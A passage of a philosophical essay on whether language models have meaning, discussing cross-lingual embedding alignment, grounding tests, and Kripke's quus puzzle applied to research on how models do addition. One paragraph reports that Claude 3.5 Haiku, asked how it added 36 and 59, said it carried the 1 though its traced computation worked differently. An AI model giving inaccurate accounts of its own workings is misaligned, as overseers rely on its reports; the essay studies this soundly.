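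Søgaard uses results like these to argue that models have more than inferential semantics, since otherwise no one could extract a dictionary from them. This inference seems too quick. English and Spanish speakers talk about similar things and draw similar conclusions, so we would expect the inferential roles of their words to match even if those roles were the only source of meaning. The results do answer Newman's charge that such matches are trivial. The distances between points were fixed in advance, and the poor result for Chinese shows that the match can fail.

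The match is between two sets of signs and bears on the world only indirectly, because the best explanation for the similar shape of texts in different languages is that their writers live in the same world. Someone who knew neither English nor Spanish could line up the two spaces and still not know what any word meant.

Matching text with pictures would come closer to matching it with the things themselves. Bender and Koller proposed a test in which a system learns from English text and a pile of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Jiaang Li, Yova Kementchedjhieva and Anders Søgaard compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that simple maps could link their spaces, more accurately for larger models. But the researchers fitted those maps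 using known pairs of words and images, which Bender and Koller's test rules out. Even a map found without pairs wouldn't settle the dispute over materialism. The photographs would be of dogs because dogs caused them, and causal theorists and their critics already disagree about whether such causes are enough to fix meaning.

### Which function a model computes

Kripke asked what makes it true that someone is adding and not quadding. Researchers can now examine the inner workings of a system that does sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got about 77%, 80% and 98% of them right.

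In each model, part of the internal state representing a number grew steadily with the number's size. Other parts moved in circles as the number increased, like the hands of clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. To add 68 and 57, the model in effect starts with each hand at its position for 68 and turns it by the amount for 57.

| Clock | 68 | 57 | Where the hand ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
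| 5 hours | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 hours | 68 | 57 | 25 |

The clocks show that the answer ends in 25, but the part that tracks size is needed to tell 125 from 25. When the researchers replaced the model's states with the ones this description predicts, the model mostly gave the same answers, so the description captures much of what produces those answers.

A mechanism for quus would have to check whether a number has reached 57, and nothing in this one does, so the earlier reply to Kripke holds for a real system. But a model that gets a fifth of its sums wrong might be adding badly, or perfectly computing a function that agrees with addition four-fifths of the time. Although the first description is much simpler, we can't learn from the clocks what the model was supposed to do. We also can't use them to distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for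 six-digit numbers. A model can handle such numbers by writing out the sum column by column, as people do, and then the written procedure is better evidence than the clocks of which function it computes.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had carried the 1. People may be just as wrong about their own methods, but someone who is wrong about their method can still be right that they were adding.

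These experiments concern how models transform numerals, so they bear on syntax, not on what the numerals stand for. Ross could accept every finding, because he expects a physical mechanism to simulate adding. Tracing a person's sums in the same detail wouldn't settle the question either, since he would say that the brain alone also only simulates adding.
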